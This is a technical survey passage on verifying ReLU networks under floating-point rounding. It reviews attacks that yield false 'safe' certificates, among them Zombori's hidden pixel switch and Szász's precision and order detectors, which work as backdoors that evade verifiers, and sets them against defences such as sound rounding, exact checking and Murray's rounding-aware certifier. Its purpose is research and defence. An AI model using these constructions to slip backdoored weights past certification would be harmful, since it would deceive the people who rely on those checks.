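Researchers long assumed that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Through the construction with 2n + m ReLUs, the hypothesis implied that verifying a ReLU network takes time exponential in the number of its ReLUs, which is a stronger bound than NP-hardness alone implies. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found algorithms that disprove the hypothesis, and both companies published the proofs in a form that the proof assistant Lean can check. This removes the argument about ReLU networks but does not make any verifier faster. According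 to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), both algorithms are purely theoretical, and Anthropic's paper states that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. Neither algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time. Whether any algorithm can is the P versus NP question. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this question was still open in late November, when the two companies published Lean proofs of a related conjecture about algebraic computation.

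Hardness results apply to tools that must settle every instance, but a tool that may answer "unknown" can always finish in polynomial time. Interval and linear bounds work this way, and they were enough for SuperSimple to prove more than a third of the true ACAS Xu instances. Unless P equals NP, a polynomial-time tool must fail on some instances, but NP-hardness doesn't establish whether these include the networks and properties engineers care about, or whether accounting for rounding would add many more failures.

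## Verified networks that fail when they run

Several researchers have attacked verifiers by constructing cases where the verifier returns "safe" but the running network still misclassifies an input. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left trained networks unchanged and searched for inputs on which the proof fails. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, chose weights that cause a rounding error inside the verifier. Szász and colleagues chose weights whose effect depends on the machine that runs the network.

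| Attack | What the attacker controls | Real function f | Running network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs at the edge of a proof | the input | safe or unsafe by a tiny margin | unsafe |
| Weights that cause errors in the verifier | the weights | unsafe | unsafe |
| Weights that react to the deployment | the weights | safe | safe in some environments, unsafe in others |

Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would expose weights that cause errors in the verifier itself. It would not expose weights whose effect depends on the deployment, because f satisfies the specification and the verifier would correctly report it as safe.

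### Searching near the edge of a proof

Few test images have a margin as small as the rounding error, so Jia and Rinard darkened each image to bring its smallest margin that low.

They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using a standard robust training method. Their verifier was MIPVerify, a complete tool that turns a ReLU network into a mixed integer program and passes it to Gurobi. It proved robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST images at changes of up to 0.1 of the brightness range, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at changes of up to 2/255. For each image with a proof, the search had three steps.

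1. Multiply every pixel by a factor between 0 and 1. A binary search looks for two factors less than 10^−7 apart, where MIPVerify returns "robust" for the brighter image and "not robust" for the darker one. Keep the brighter image.
2. Find the worst image within the permitted distance of it, meaning the one with the smallest margin. To do this, demand a minimum margin and raise it until MIPVerify returns a counterexample.
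3. Change small patches of that worst image at random, by up to 2 × 10^−7 per pixel, and keep each change that lowers the computed margin. Stop when the network outputs a different class, or after 1,000 rounds.

The random changes work because rounding makes the output erratic at this scale. When Jia and Rinard varied a single pixel by up to 10^−6, the scores jumped up and down. Over the real numbers, the scores would have followed a straight line, because no ReLU switched on or off.

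The experiment ran each network with five convolution programs from PyTorch and tried 32 images per dataset, for 320 cases in total. The table shows how many of the 32 images led to a misclassification.

| Convolution program | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
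| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 cases. The Winograd program, which rearranges a convolution to make it faster but increases rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. Many attempts failed because MIPVerify timed out before the search had come close enough to the edge. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the remaining margin was below 8.3 × 10^−7. In 18 of those, the running network misclassified the worst image before any random change.

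The search first pushed every image to the edge, so the 26% success rate is not the share of ordinary certificates that are false. The attacker also needs to set pixels far more finely than an ordinary 8-bit image file allows, where neighbouring values differ by 1/255, or about 0.004. The network's own rounding may not have caused every failure. Jia and Rinard allowed for an error of about 3 × 10^−6 in MIPVerify's answers, so some of the 82 images may violate the specification over the real numbers too.

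CROWN, an early bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on, has looser bounds and was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds are too loose to prove robustness when the margin is that small, and the looseness happens to absorb the rounding error.

The looseness offers no protection if the attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a small network whose first score comes from a ReLU and whose second score is always 10^−7. The ReLU's largest possible input is exactly 0, so over the real numbers the second class always wins. CROWN proved this after merging several layers that are always on into one, as verifiers commonly do. The running network computes those layers one by one, and its rounding error can push the first score above 10^−7. The search found inputs where this happens for all five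 convolution programs. An attacker could then multiply the scores by ten million to make them look normal.

Jia and Rinard reject safety margins, such as claiming robustness only up to 0.09999 after proving it for 0.1, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough for a given network.

### A network that causes an error in the verifier

Zombori and colleagues designed a network for which MIPVerify's verdict is wrong even about f. It takes one number x between 0 and 1 and computes

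- A = ReLU(x − 1/2)
- B = ReLU(1 + σA), where σ is below −2
- C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), where ω is at least 2^54
- the two scores y₁ = C and y₂ = ReLU(1 − 2C).

For x up to 1/2, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1 and the first class wins. Just above 1/2, B drops slightly below 1. Multiplying by ω turns that drop into a large negative number, so C is 0 and the second class wins.

The running network adds the bias of 1 last, after the two large terms have cancelled, so it agrees with f. But the solver behind MIPVerify reorders the arithmetic. If it computes ω + 1 − ω in double precision, rounding removes the 1, so C appears to be 0 and the second class appears to win for every x.

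Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input between 0 and 1 gets a different class from x = 0.75. About half of the inputs in that range do. The researchers tried 500 values of σ with 17 values of ω, using three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). Each solver wrongly ruled out a counterexample for every combination.

They then used the small network as a hidden switch in an MNIST classifier with 98.11% accuracy. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch moves every prediction to the next digit. That pixel is black in all MNIST images, so the accuracy on the test set does not change. An attacker who can change pixels by up to 0.1 can always trigger the switch, so every test image is vulnerable. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% were vulnerable, the same figure as for the original classifier.

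A weight of 2^54 is easy to spot, but it can be replaced by a product of many smaller weights spread over extra layers. These weights are typically about 6.5 with 20 extra layers and about 2.1 with 50. MIPVerify's verdict was still wrong for at least 92% of these networks at ω = 2^54, and for all of them at larger values of ω.

Testing with standard attacks did better than proof on the simple version of the backdoor. One attack found it for more than 30% of the images and another for more than 90%. Both attacks missed the backdoor when its trigger was a pattern of several light and dark pixels.

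Brief trials with other verifiers gave mixed results. Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images it tried on the backdoored classifier. Nnenum did so for 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which adds a mixed integer solver to a method designed to handle rounding soundly, did so for 33 of 980. ReluVal, which could run only the small network, correctly found a counterexample. Zombori and colleagues call these results preliminary, and Neurify's results may come from a bug.

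### Sound rounding inside the verifier

One quick defence is to add random noise to the weights before verification. Relative changes of 10^−9 barely affect a trained network, but with ω = 2^54 they leave a remainder in the millions where the two large terms used to cancel to 0. If the remainder is negative, neuron C is permanently off and the backdoor no longer works. If it is positive, C is far too large to vanish in rounding, so the verifier can detect it. On a noisy copy with a working switch, MIPVerify revealed the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. Zombori and colleagues present this as a fix for their own construction and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

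A more general fix is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For ω = 2^54, the sum ω + 1 lies between the neighbouring double-precision numbers 2^54 and 2^54 + 4. Subtracting ω gives the interval [0, 4], which contains the true value 1, so the verifier can no longer conclude that C is 0. It has to split the problem further or return "unknown".

This kind of rounding is difficult to use on fast hardware. Tsao and Talbot point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyTorch does not let a program choose the rounding direction. PyRAT's guarantee therefore covers only CPUs, where frequent switching between rounding directions slows the tool down.

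In 2026, Tsao and Talbot tested the consequences on nine networks from the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark. They gave each tool five minutes per network and switched off the fast counterexample searches that many verifiers run first.

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Wrong "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 6 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN (CPU) | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN (GPU) | 0 | 1 |
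| PyRAT (GPU) | 1 | 2 |
| PyRAT with sound rounding (CPU) | 1 | 0 |
| JET, with sound rounding (CPU and GPU) | 2 | 0 |

JET is Tsao and Talbot's own solver. Sound rounding avoided wrong verdicts here, but the tools that used it reached few verdicts. Nobody designed these networks to provoke rounding errors. They probably do so because a counterexample has to hit certain output values exactly, so a bound that is slightly too tight can exclude it. The experiment is small and does not distinguish rounding errors from other possible bugs. α,β-CROWN, run with its usual settings, made no mistakes on the same benchmark in the 2025 competition.

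### Proofs checked in exact arithmetic

A verifier can also compute with ordinary rounding and write out a proof for a separate program to check in exact fractions. Branch and bound suits this fairly well because its search ends in many separate cases, each with a set of linear inequalities that has no solution. A short proof of that is a list of multipliers, one per inequality, that combine the inequalities into a contradiction.

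Suppose one case requires a + b ≤ 1, a ≥ 0.6 and b ≥ 0.5. With all three multipliers equal to 1, the last two inequalities add up to a + b ≥ 1.1, which contradicts the first. The checker multiplies, adds and compares, and doesn't have to search. It also confirms that the cases together cover the whole input region.

The multipliers may come from a solver that rounds. If one of them is 1.000001 instead of 1, the addition leaves a small multiple of b. When b lies between 0 and 1, this remainder is at most 10^−6, far less than the gap of 0.1, so the contradiction still holds. For the network of Zombori and colleagues, a wrong "safe" verdict would need a proof that ω + 1 − ω is at most 0, which an exact checker rejects because it computes the result as 1.

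Checking takes much less computation than solving the whole problem exactly. Jia and Rinard considered exact solvers but doubted they would be fast enough. They also noted that preparing the problem, which includes computing bounds on each neuron, would have to be exact too. A checker avoids the slow search but still has to confirm those bounds.

VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs. More exact work exists for a simpler kind of certificate. Murray describes a robustness certifier by Tobler and colleagues (2025) that computes in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the network's margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at an image is greater than L × ε, no change to the image of size up to ε can reduce the margin to 0.

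Even this certifier issued false certificates for networks that run in single precision. Murray took its MNIST network, added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and subtracted the combined effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in each neuron's signal, and adding up such large products causes further errors.

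The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the change. The certifier still issued robustness certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within that distance that the running network classifies differently. Similar changes to a network for pictures of clothing and one for CIFAR-10 led to 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. All the images found this way use ordinary 8-bit pixels, and the search may have missed others.

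### Neurons that detect the deployment

Szász and colleagues build networks that use the same gap as a switch. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of f, and practically sound if the bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. Their networks exploit verifiers that are theoretically sound but not practically sound.

The precision detector computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. An attacker can connect it to a backdoor that activates when the result is 0. A verifier that computes in double precision then analyses the network with the backdoor inactive, but the backdoor activates when the network is deployed in single precision. Rounding outwards does not help, because the sum is exact in double precision.

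The order detector is a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2^24, then −2^24. In single precision, its result depends on the order of the terms:

| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| The ones, then 2^24, then −2^24 | 512 |
| 2^24, then −2^24, then the ones | 512 |
| 2^24, then the ones one at a time, then −2^24 | 0 |
| 2^24, then the ones in groups of three with the last two together, then −2^24 | 682 |

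When the machine adds a single 1 to 2^24, the tie rule rounds the sum back down to 2^24, so the 1 is lost. If the machine adds the 1s in groups of three, the first sum is 2^24 + 3, which lies midway between two representable numbers. The tie rule rounds it up to 2^24 + 4, and every later group also counts as four.

One MNIST classifier that Szász and colleagues built this way was correct on 98.11% of the test images in one environment and on 0.11% in another. Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the detector switches the network to systematically wrong answers rather than just adding noise.

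They tested a range of established verifiers on several such networks. Every verifier missed at least the precision attack and the hardest of the order-based attacks. Since f itself is safe in these attacks, a perfect verifier for f would miss them too.

### When interval bounds cover the running network

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier performs the same operations as the deployed network, in the same order and with the same precision. Rounding to the nearest number always gives a result between rounding down and rounding up, so if the interval contains the machine's value before an operation, it also contains the machine's value afterwards. This holds for each operation in turn, and so for the whole network.

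The guarantee fails in general when the order varies. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small example in double precision, where numbers above 2^53 are 2 apart:

| Order | Machine's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

If a verifier adds the ones first, the result is exact, so rounding outwards doesn't widen the interval, which contains a single number. A machine that starts with 2^53 returns a number outside that interval. Similarly, a verifier that adds the 512 ones first gets [512, 512] for the order detector, while the deployed neuron may output 0.

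To be practically sound under every order of addition, a verifier would need bounds that cover all of them, since there are too many to try one by one. Ten terms can be added in pairs in 34,459,425 ways, and a typical neuron has hundreds of terms. Zombori and colleagues had already warned about this problem for parallel hardware, where the order may change from run to run.

Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the order of additions that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. A proof would only rule out a fast way to find the exact extremes in every case. A verifier could instead use the general bound on a sum's rounding error, which holds for any order and takes almost no time to compute. For the order detector, this bound is about 1,028, so the output must lie within that distance of the exact value, 512. That range includes 0 and 682, so a verifier that used it would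 not overlook the backdoor.

In February 2026 Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for changes in the order of addition and can bound the output of these detectors. The method was still awaiting publication.

### Networks with ordinary weights

Zombori et al. and Szász et al. needed terms as large as 2^54 or 2^24 that cancel almost exactly, which training is very unlikely to produce by accident. Jia and Rinard's attack shows that normally trained networks also have false certificates, but only for inputs chosen with extreme care.

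Murray provides the best evidence on how close such inputs have to be. He searched for counterexamples to the exact certifier on its three original networks, without added biases, and stopped after finding 30 for each. The search could choose any floating-point input, including images next to the boundary between two classes. The table gives the range of distances ε at which certificates failed.

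| Number format | Distance at which certificates failed |
|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 4 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−3 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

The usual values of ε for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger than the single-precision distances. This is consistent with Murray's search, which found no rounding failures among certified test images at those values. However, the search covered only 8-bit images and could have missed some failures.

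Half precision is less reassuring because the largest distance in the table is only about 16 to 33 times smaller than the usual values of ε. Many accelerators run networks in 16-bit formats, and PyTorch's default mode for convolutions on recent Nvidia GPUs keeps no more digits of each input than half precision does, although it computes sums more precisely. Evidence from single-precision networks may not apply to networks run in these ways.

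Platforms can also depart from the standard in ways that hardly affect an ordinary network. Murray tested TensorFlow, another widely used machine-learning library, and found that in single and double precision it replaces extremely small numbers with 0 and has no supported way to turn this off. In single precision, this affects only numbers below about 10^−38. The replacement would rarely change a classification, but a bit-precise proof that assumes the IEEE standard does not strictly apply to a network running in TensorFlow.

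Some failures require no attacker, such as the decreases in SoftSign and the few VNN-COMP counterexamples that Manino and colleagues could not reproduce in C. Murray also cites Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that rounding can make a certifier overstate the safe distance, and that adversarial examples exist between the true distance and the reported one. All these failures involve tiny differences and matter most at the exact limit of a proof.

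If a network's owner trained it and runs it in single precision, rounding is therefore unlikely to overturn a robustness proof at the usual values of ε. The risk is greater when someone else supplies the weights. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network, and Zombori and colleagues describe an authority that certifies AI systems. In both cases, the supplier has a reason to design weights that pass the check.

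Adding noise to the weights would help against the order detector only if the noise were much stronger than before. In single precision, a relative change of 10^−9 disappears when the machine stores the weight. A change of 10^−6 moves a weight of 2^24 by at most 17, too little to hide the difference between 0 and 512. A change of 10^−3 moves it by up to about 17,000, which would usually be enough to hide that difference. With noise that strong, the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues tested lost only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. But an attacker who expects the noise could use larger numbers, and the noise might reduce accuracy more in a network with more sensitive weights.

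## Extending real-number proofs to floating-point execution

Rounding can invalidate a proof only if the network's margin is smaller than the rounding error. A certifier can therefore account for rounding without modelling individual bits. It proves over the real numbers that the margin is at least m everywhere in the input region, computes a bound E on how far rounding can move the margin, and accepts only if m exceeds E. Jia and Rinard rejected safety margins because nothing guaranteed that they were large enough, but here the bound E provides that guarantee.

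An engineer can also reverse the two steps by computing E first and then using an infinite-precision verifier to prove that the margin exceeds E instead of 0. The verifier needs no new features, but its own arithmetic must still be sound.

### The rounding error of one neuron

Error analysis starts by modeling each floating-point operation as returning the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where |δ| ≤ u. In single precision, u = 2^−24.

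A neuron computes a dot product w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Each product rounds once when the machine multiplies, and again at every addition it passes through, of which there are at most n − 1. It therefore picks up at most n factors of the form 1 + δ. Together they can change it by a relative amount of at most (1 + u)^n − 1, which is no more than

γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

Adding up the changes gives the standard bound:

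|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

*TAO* (2025) derives the version for a plain sum, which uses γₙ₋₁ because there are no multiplications to round.

For a neuron that takes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input, γ₇₈₄ is about 4.7 × 10^−5. If the absolute values of its weight-pixel products add up to 20, the computed sum is within 0.00094 of the exact sum.

The bound holds only if the product nu is below 1 and no step overflows, since the model doesn't cover infinity. Products smaller than about 10^−38 lose relative accuracy, but adding 2^−150 to the bound for each product accounts for this.

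The analysis must also use the precision the network actually runs in. Suppose a GPU silently shortens each weight and input to 11 significant bits, much as PyTorch's default mode for convolutions does on recent Nvidia hardware. Even if the GPU rounds to the nearest value, the neuron's error can reach about 0.02, about 20 times the single-precision bound.

### Every order of addition at once

Each product passes through at most n − 1 additions regardless of the order of addition, so the bound holds for every order. It also covers fused multiply-add instructions, which only remove roundings. It does not cover the Winograd algorithm for convolutions, which computes the result from different products and needs its own analysis.

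Knowing the order of the additions allows a tighter bound. If the machine adds 784 products in pairs, as a balanced tree, each product passes through at most ten additions. The factor is then γ₁₁, about 70 times smaller than γ₇₈₄.

The order detector adds 512 ones, 2^24 and −2^24. These are 514 terms with 513 additions, and their absolute values add up to 33,554,944. The bound is

γ₅₁₃ × 33,554,944 ≈ 1,026.

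The earlier figure of 1,028 counted one rounding too many. The corrected bound is at least as large as the actual error of 512, so a certifier that used it would reject the network.

The bound works even better on the smaller example from Szász, which adds 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision. It is almost exactly 2, which gives a range from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4. This range covers the result of every summation order and is barely wider than the interval an analyser gets by starting with 2^53.

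The bound is compatible with the conjecture by Szász and colleagues that finding the worst order is NP-hard, because it doesn't identify that order. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, a fast certifier can still be sound, but it will sometimes fail to certify a network that is safe in every order.

Statistical bounds are less pessimistic because rounding errors often cancel, so the total tends to grow with the square root of n instead of n. Higham and Mary gave the first rigorous result of this kind by treating the errors as independent random variables with zero mean, according to *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024). That assumption is reasonable for many ordinary networks but unsafe if someone else chooses the weights. In the order detector, all 512 errors have the same sign, so replacing 513 with its square root would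 give a bound of about 45, less than a tenth of the actual error.

### From two layers to a decision

A made-up network shows how the error can affect the decision. It has 784 inputs between 0 and 1, ten hidden ReLUs and two output scores, with no biases. The absolute values of the incoming weights add up to 20 for each hidden neuron and 3 for each score.

| Step | Calculation | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
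| Sum in a hidden neuron | γ₇₈₄ × 20 | 0.00094 |
| After the ReLU | a ReLU adds no error and never enlarges one | 0.00094 |
| Hidden errors passed on to a score | 3 × 0.00094 | 0.00280 |
| New rounding in the score | γ₁₀ × 3 × 20 | 0.00004 |
| One score | 0.00280 + 0.00004 | 0.00284 |
| Difference between the scores | 2 × 0.00284 | 0.0057 |

These bounds use only the weights and the limits on the inputs, so they hold for every image. If a verifier has proved that the margin in real arithmetic is at least 0.2 throughout a region, the network running in single precision makes the same decision everywhere in that region. A proved margin of only 0.003 is too small to guarantee this, so the result is "unknown".

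Almost all of the final error comes from the first layer. The second layer multiplied the first layer's errors by up to three. A certifier for deep networks therefore has to track how much each layer can amplify the errors it receives, as well as how much rounding error it adds.

### A Lipschitz certificate that includes rounding

Murray turned this idea into a complete certifier in 2026. It builds on the exact certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which accepts an image if the margin m(x) is greater than L × ε, where L is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change.

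The running network has no such constant. Two neighbouring floating-point inputs can give outputs that differ by a whole rounding step, however close together the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the real function f and accounts for rounding separately. The new certificate requires, for every competing class,

m̂(x) − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin the running network computes for the image, E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at that image, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Both bounds are necessary because L applies only to f. The proof uses E₁ to relate the computed margin at x to the real one, L to bound how much the real margin can change within ε, and E₂ to relate the real margin at the new input to the computed one.

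Suppose the computed margin is 0.9, L = 2, ε = 0.3, and the two rounding bounds are 0.01 each. The left-hand side is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.28, so the certifier accepts. With a computed margin of 0.61, the left-hand side would be −0.01 and the certifier would reject, although the check would pass without the rounding bounds.

To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier goes through the network layer by layer. If D is the largest error that can enter a layer, then the error that leaves it is at most

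αD + β.

In the made-up network, the second layer had α = 3 and β = 0.00004. Murray treats errors as vectors and measures their length, so α is close to the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. The term β covers the rounding error that the layer adds, and it grows with the size of the numbers in the layer. Before using these formulas for a layer, the certifier checks that no product or sum in the layer can overflow for any input within ε.

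The theorem covers fully connected networks that follow IEEE 754, round to the nearest number and use activation functions that do not round, such as ReLU. An extension covers platforms such as TensorFlow that replace extremely small numbers with 0, and it barely changes the bounds in single precision. Murray developed the theory with generative AI and checked the main proofs, but not the extension, in the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so a bug in it could still cause a false certificate.

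### How many certificates survive

Murray tested six single-precision networks. Three were the image networks of Tobler and colleagues, two were for handwritten letters and digits (EMNIST), and one was for records of particle collisions (HIGGS). The largest has about 4.2 million weights. The table shows the share of test inputs that received a certificate.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements | Time per input |
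|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 2 to 5 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 4 to 9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% | 6 to 14 ms |
| HIGGS | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 4 to 14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% | 4 to 8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% | 8 to 16 ms |

On five of the six networks, at least 92% of the certificates survive even without measurements. On CIFAR-10 only 41% do.

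The measurements come from running the same network in double precision before deployment. The worst-case bounds assume that every layer stretches its input as much as possible, which rarely happens. The double-precision run shows how large the numbers in each layer are and how far the single-precision result is from a much more accurate one. Adding the double-precision run's own small error bound keeps the certificate sound. The method recovered about half of the lost certificates on CIFAR-10 and about four-fifths on HIGGS.

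Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 result to the task rather than the size of the network, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 percentage points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its length as a vector is about 207 times ε, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Large inputs produce large rounding errors, while a small ε keeps the allowance for changes to the image small, and both are subtracted from the margin. On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding was on average slightly larger than the allowance for changes to the image, whereas on EMNIST it was 8% as large.

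The size of the network probably matters too. The relative length of the inputs accounts for a sixfold difference between the two networks, but the rounding allowances differ by a factor of about 14. The first layer on CIFAR-10 sums four times as many terms, which may explain part of the rest. In a separate test on HIGGS, Murray widened the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons, and the loss grew from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With measurements, the loss stayed below 1.5 points.

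In double precision, the certifier issued exactly the same certificates as it did without rounding, so users who can run these networks in double precision lose no certificates to rounding.

The certifier also rejected every false certificate from Murray's earlier searches. On the networks with large added biases, it rejected everything, including 9,549 cases for MNIST. The search had shown only 24 of those rejections to be necessary. Some of the other images may well be robust, but the certifier cannot identify them.

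The certificates depend on accurate spectral norms. Simple formulas overestimate each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and multiplying these factors across the layers would leave no certificates at all. Tobler and colleagues used a tighter method in exact fractions, which took tens of hours on CIFAR-10. Murray cut the time to 19.5 seconds by running the same method in double precision, and added a bound on the rounding error.

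Fast certificates that account for rounding are therefore possible for networks with millions of weights, far larger than the software verifiers could handle. The comparison is limited because Murray's networks were specially trained to keep L small, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies only 58% of the images correctly. The method also returns no counterexamples, so the engineer has no input to examine when certification fails.

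### Adding rounding to bound propagation

Verifiers that propagate bounds can account for rounding error at every step instead of adding one allowance at the end. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) introduced GPUPoly, which works backwards through the network with linear bounds. It replaces each coefficient with an interval and rounds the intervals outwards. To allow for different orders of addition, it also moves each term of a sum to the next representable number. These changes double the memory and more than double the number of operations.

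Murray compared the two approaches on five image networks. GPUPoly's single-precision mode proved almost nothing on four of them, partly because its analysis also runs in single precision. Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to run the analysis in double precision while still allowing for single-precision rounding in the network's multiplications. The modified version leaves out some of the rounding in additions, so it allows for less rounding error than a sound verifier must. The table gives the share of test images that each tool proved both robust and correctly classified.

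| Network | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, modified | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 71.3% | 70.1% |

GPUPoly's small rounding allowances compound as it works back through many wide layers, whereas Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the final margin. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly proved more than Murray's certifier when both ignored rounding, because its bounds are more precise, but far less when both accounted for it. Murray's certifier was also at least ten times faster, even though it ran on a laptop and GPUPoly ran on a GPU.

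Murray's method had an advantage because the networks' training was designed for Lipschitz certificates. But GPUPoly's task was easier, because it only had to cover a smaller region around each image.

GPUPoly's claim to cover every order of addition also looks doubtful. Moving each term by one representable step allows for roughly one rounding per term, but in the order detector 2^24 can pass through more than 500 additions. If a single-precision analysis of that sum added the ones first, this method would give a range of roughly 508 to 517, but the machine can return 0. Murray accepts the claim without testing it.

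FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic bound the order detector, but Szász gave no figures for their speed, the size of network they can handle, or the number of certificates they lose on ordinary networks.

### Solvers that allow for rounding

Bound propagation alone may be too imprecise, and branch and bound would need a solver that stays sound as it splits the problem. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), by Shifu Yang and colleagues, presents FMIPVerify, which uses mixed integer programming. It replaces rounded values with real intervals that contain them, so the solver can treat the network as a set of inequalities over real numbers. According to Murray, its tests used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about ten times smaller than those in the tables above.

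Rounding in the optimiser can undermine this kind of encoding. Tsao and Talbot gave Gurobi a system of six trigonometric equations and compared its solution with that of IBEX, a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the corresponding intervals, though only by about 10^−14. The equations don't describe a neural network, but the result confirms that Gurobi's answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

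Their solver, JET, applies the interval approach to networks by enclosing every neuron's value in an interval and rounding the bounds outwards. It narrows these intervals by working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the required outputs. If the intervals still permit a violation, it tests the midpoint of the input region and then splits the region in two. It never splits on a ReLU, because the inputs determine every neuron's value. It gives up on regions narrower than 10^−6.

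JET's two correct verdicts on the nine SAT ReLU networks were both counterexamples, so it has not proved any of these networks safe. Its intervals are meant to enclose the real function f, so a proof by JET would generally need a separate bound on the network's rounding error.

### Choosing the program to fit the proof

The methods described so far take an existing program and bound its error. An engineer who controls the code can instead decide how much error is safe and then generate a program that stays within that limit. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this for networks that control vehicles, where safety depends on an endless sequence of decisions.

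One of their examples is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall. If it can only move forwards, the rule "choose v so that p − Tv is at least 0" is safe over the real numbers. But when p is 0 the only permitted speed is 0, and the slightest error makes the robot hit the wall. Braking earlier does not help, since small errors can still add up until the robot reaches the wall. If the robot can reverse, it can leave room for an error of up to δ by choosing v so that

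p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0.

The method first checks that the control rule always allows an action that remains safe under any error up to δ. The paper's title refers to this as a game in which a good demon chooses the action and a bad angel chooses the error. Next, a verifier for real-valued networks is used to prove that the network's action is always safe under such errors. Finally, the tool Daisy generates fixed-point code for the network and proves that its rounding error is at most δ.

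For a simple robot controller, δ was 0.25. A version with 32-bit numbers had an error of at most 5.4 × 10^−6, far smaller than necessary. Daisy found a version that used numbers of at most 17 bits and was still safe, and the number of machine cycles fell from 68 to 30.

Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to adaptive cruise control and to VCAS, a system that avoids mid-air collisions by telling aircraft to climb or descend.

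| Network | ReLUs | Proof without errors | Proof with errors up to δ | Bits needed if all numbers have the same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 32 |
| VCAS, "do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
| VCAS, "do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

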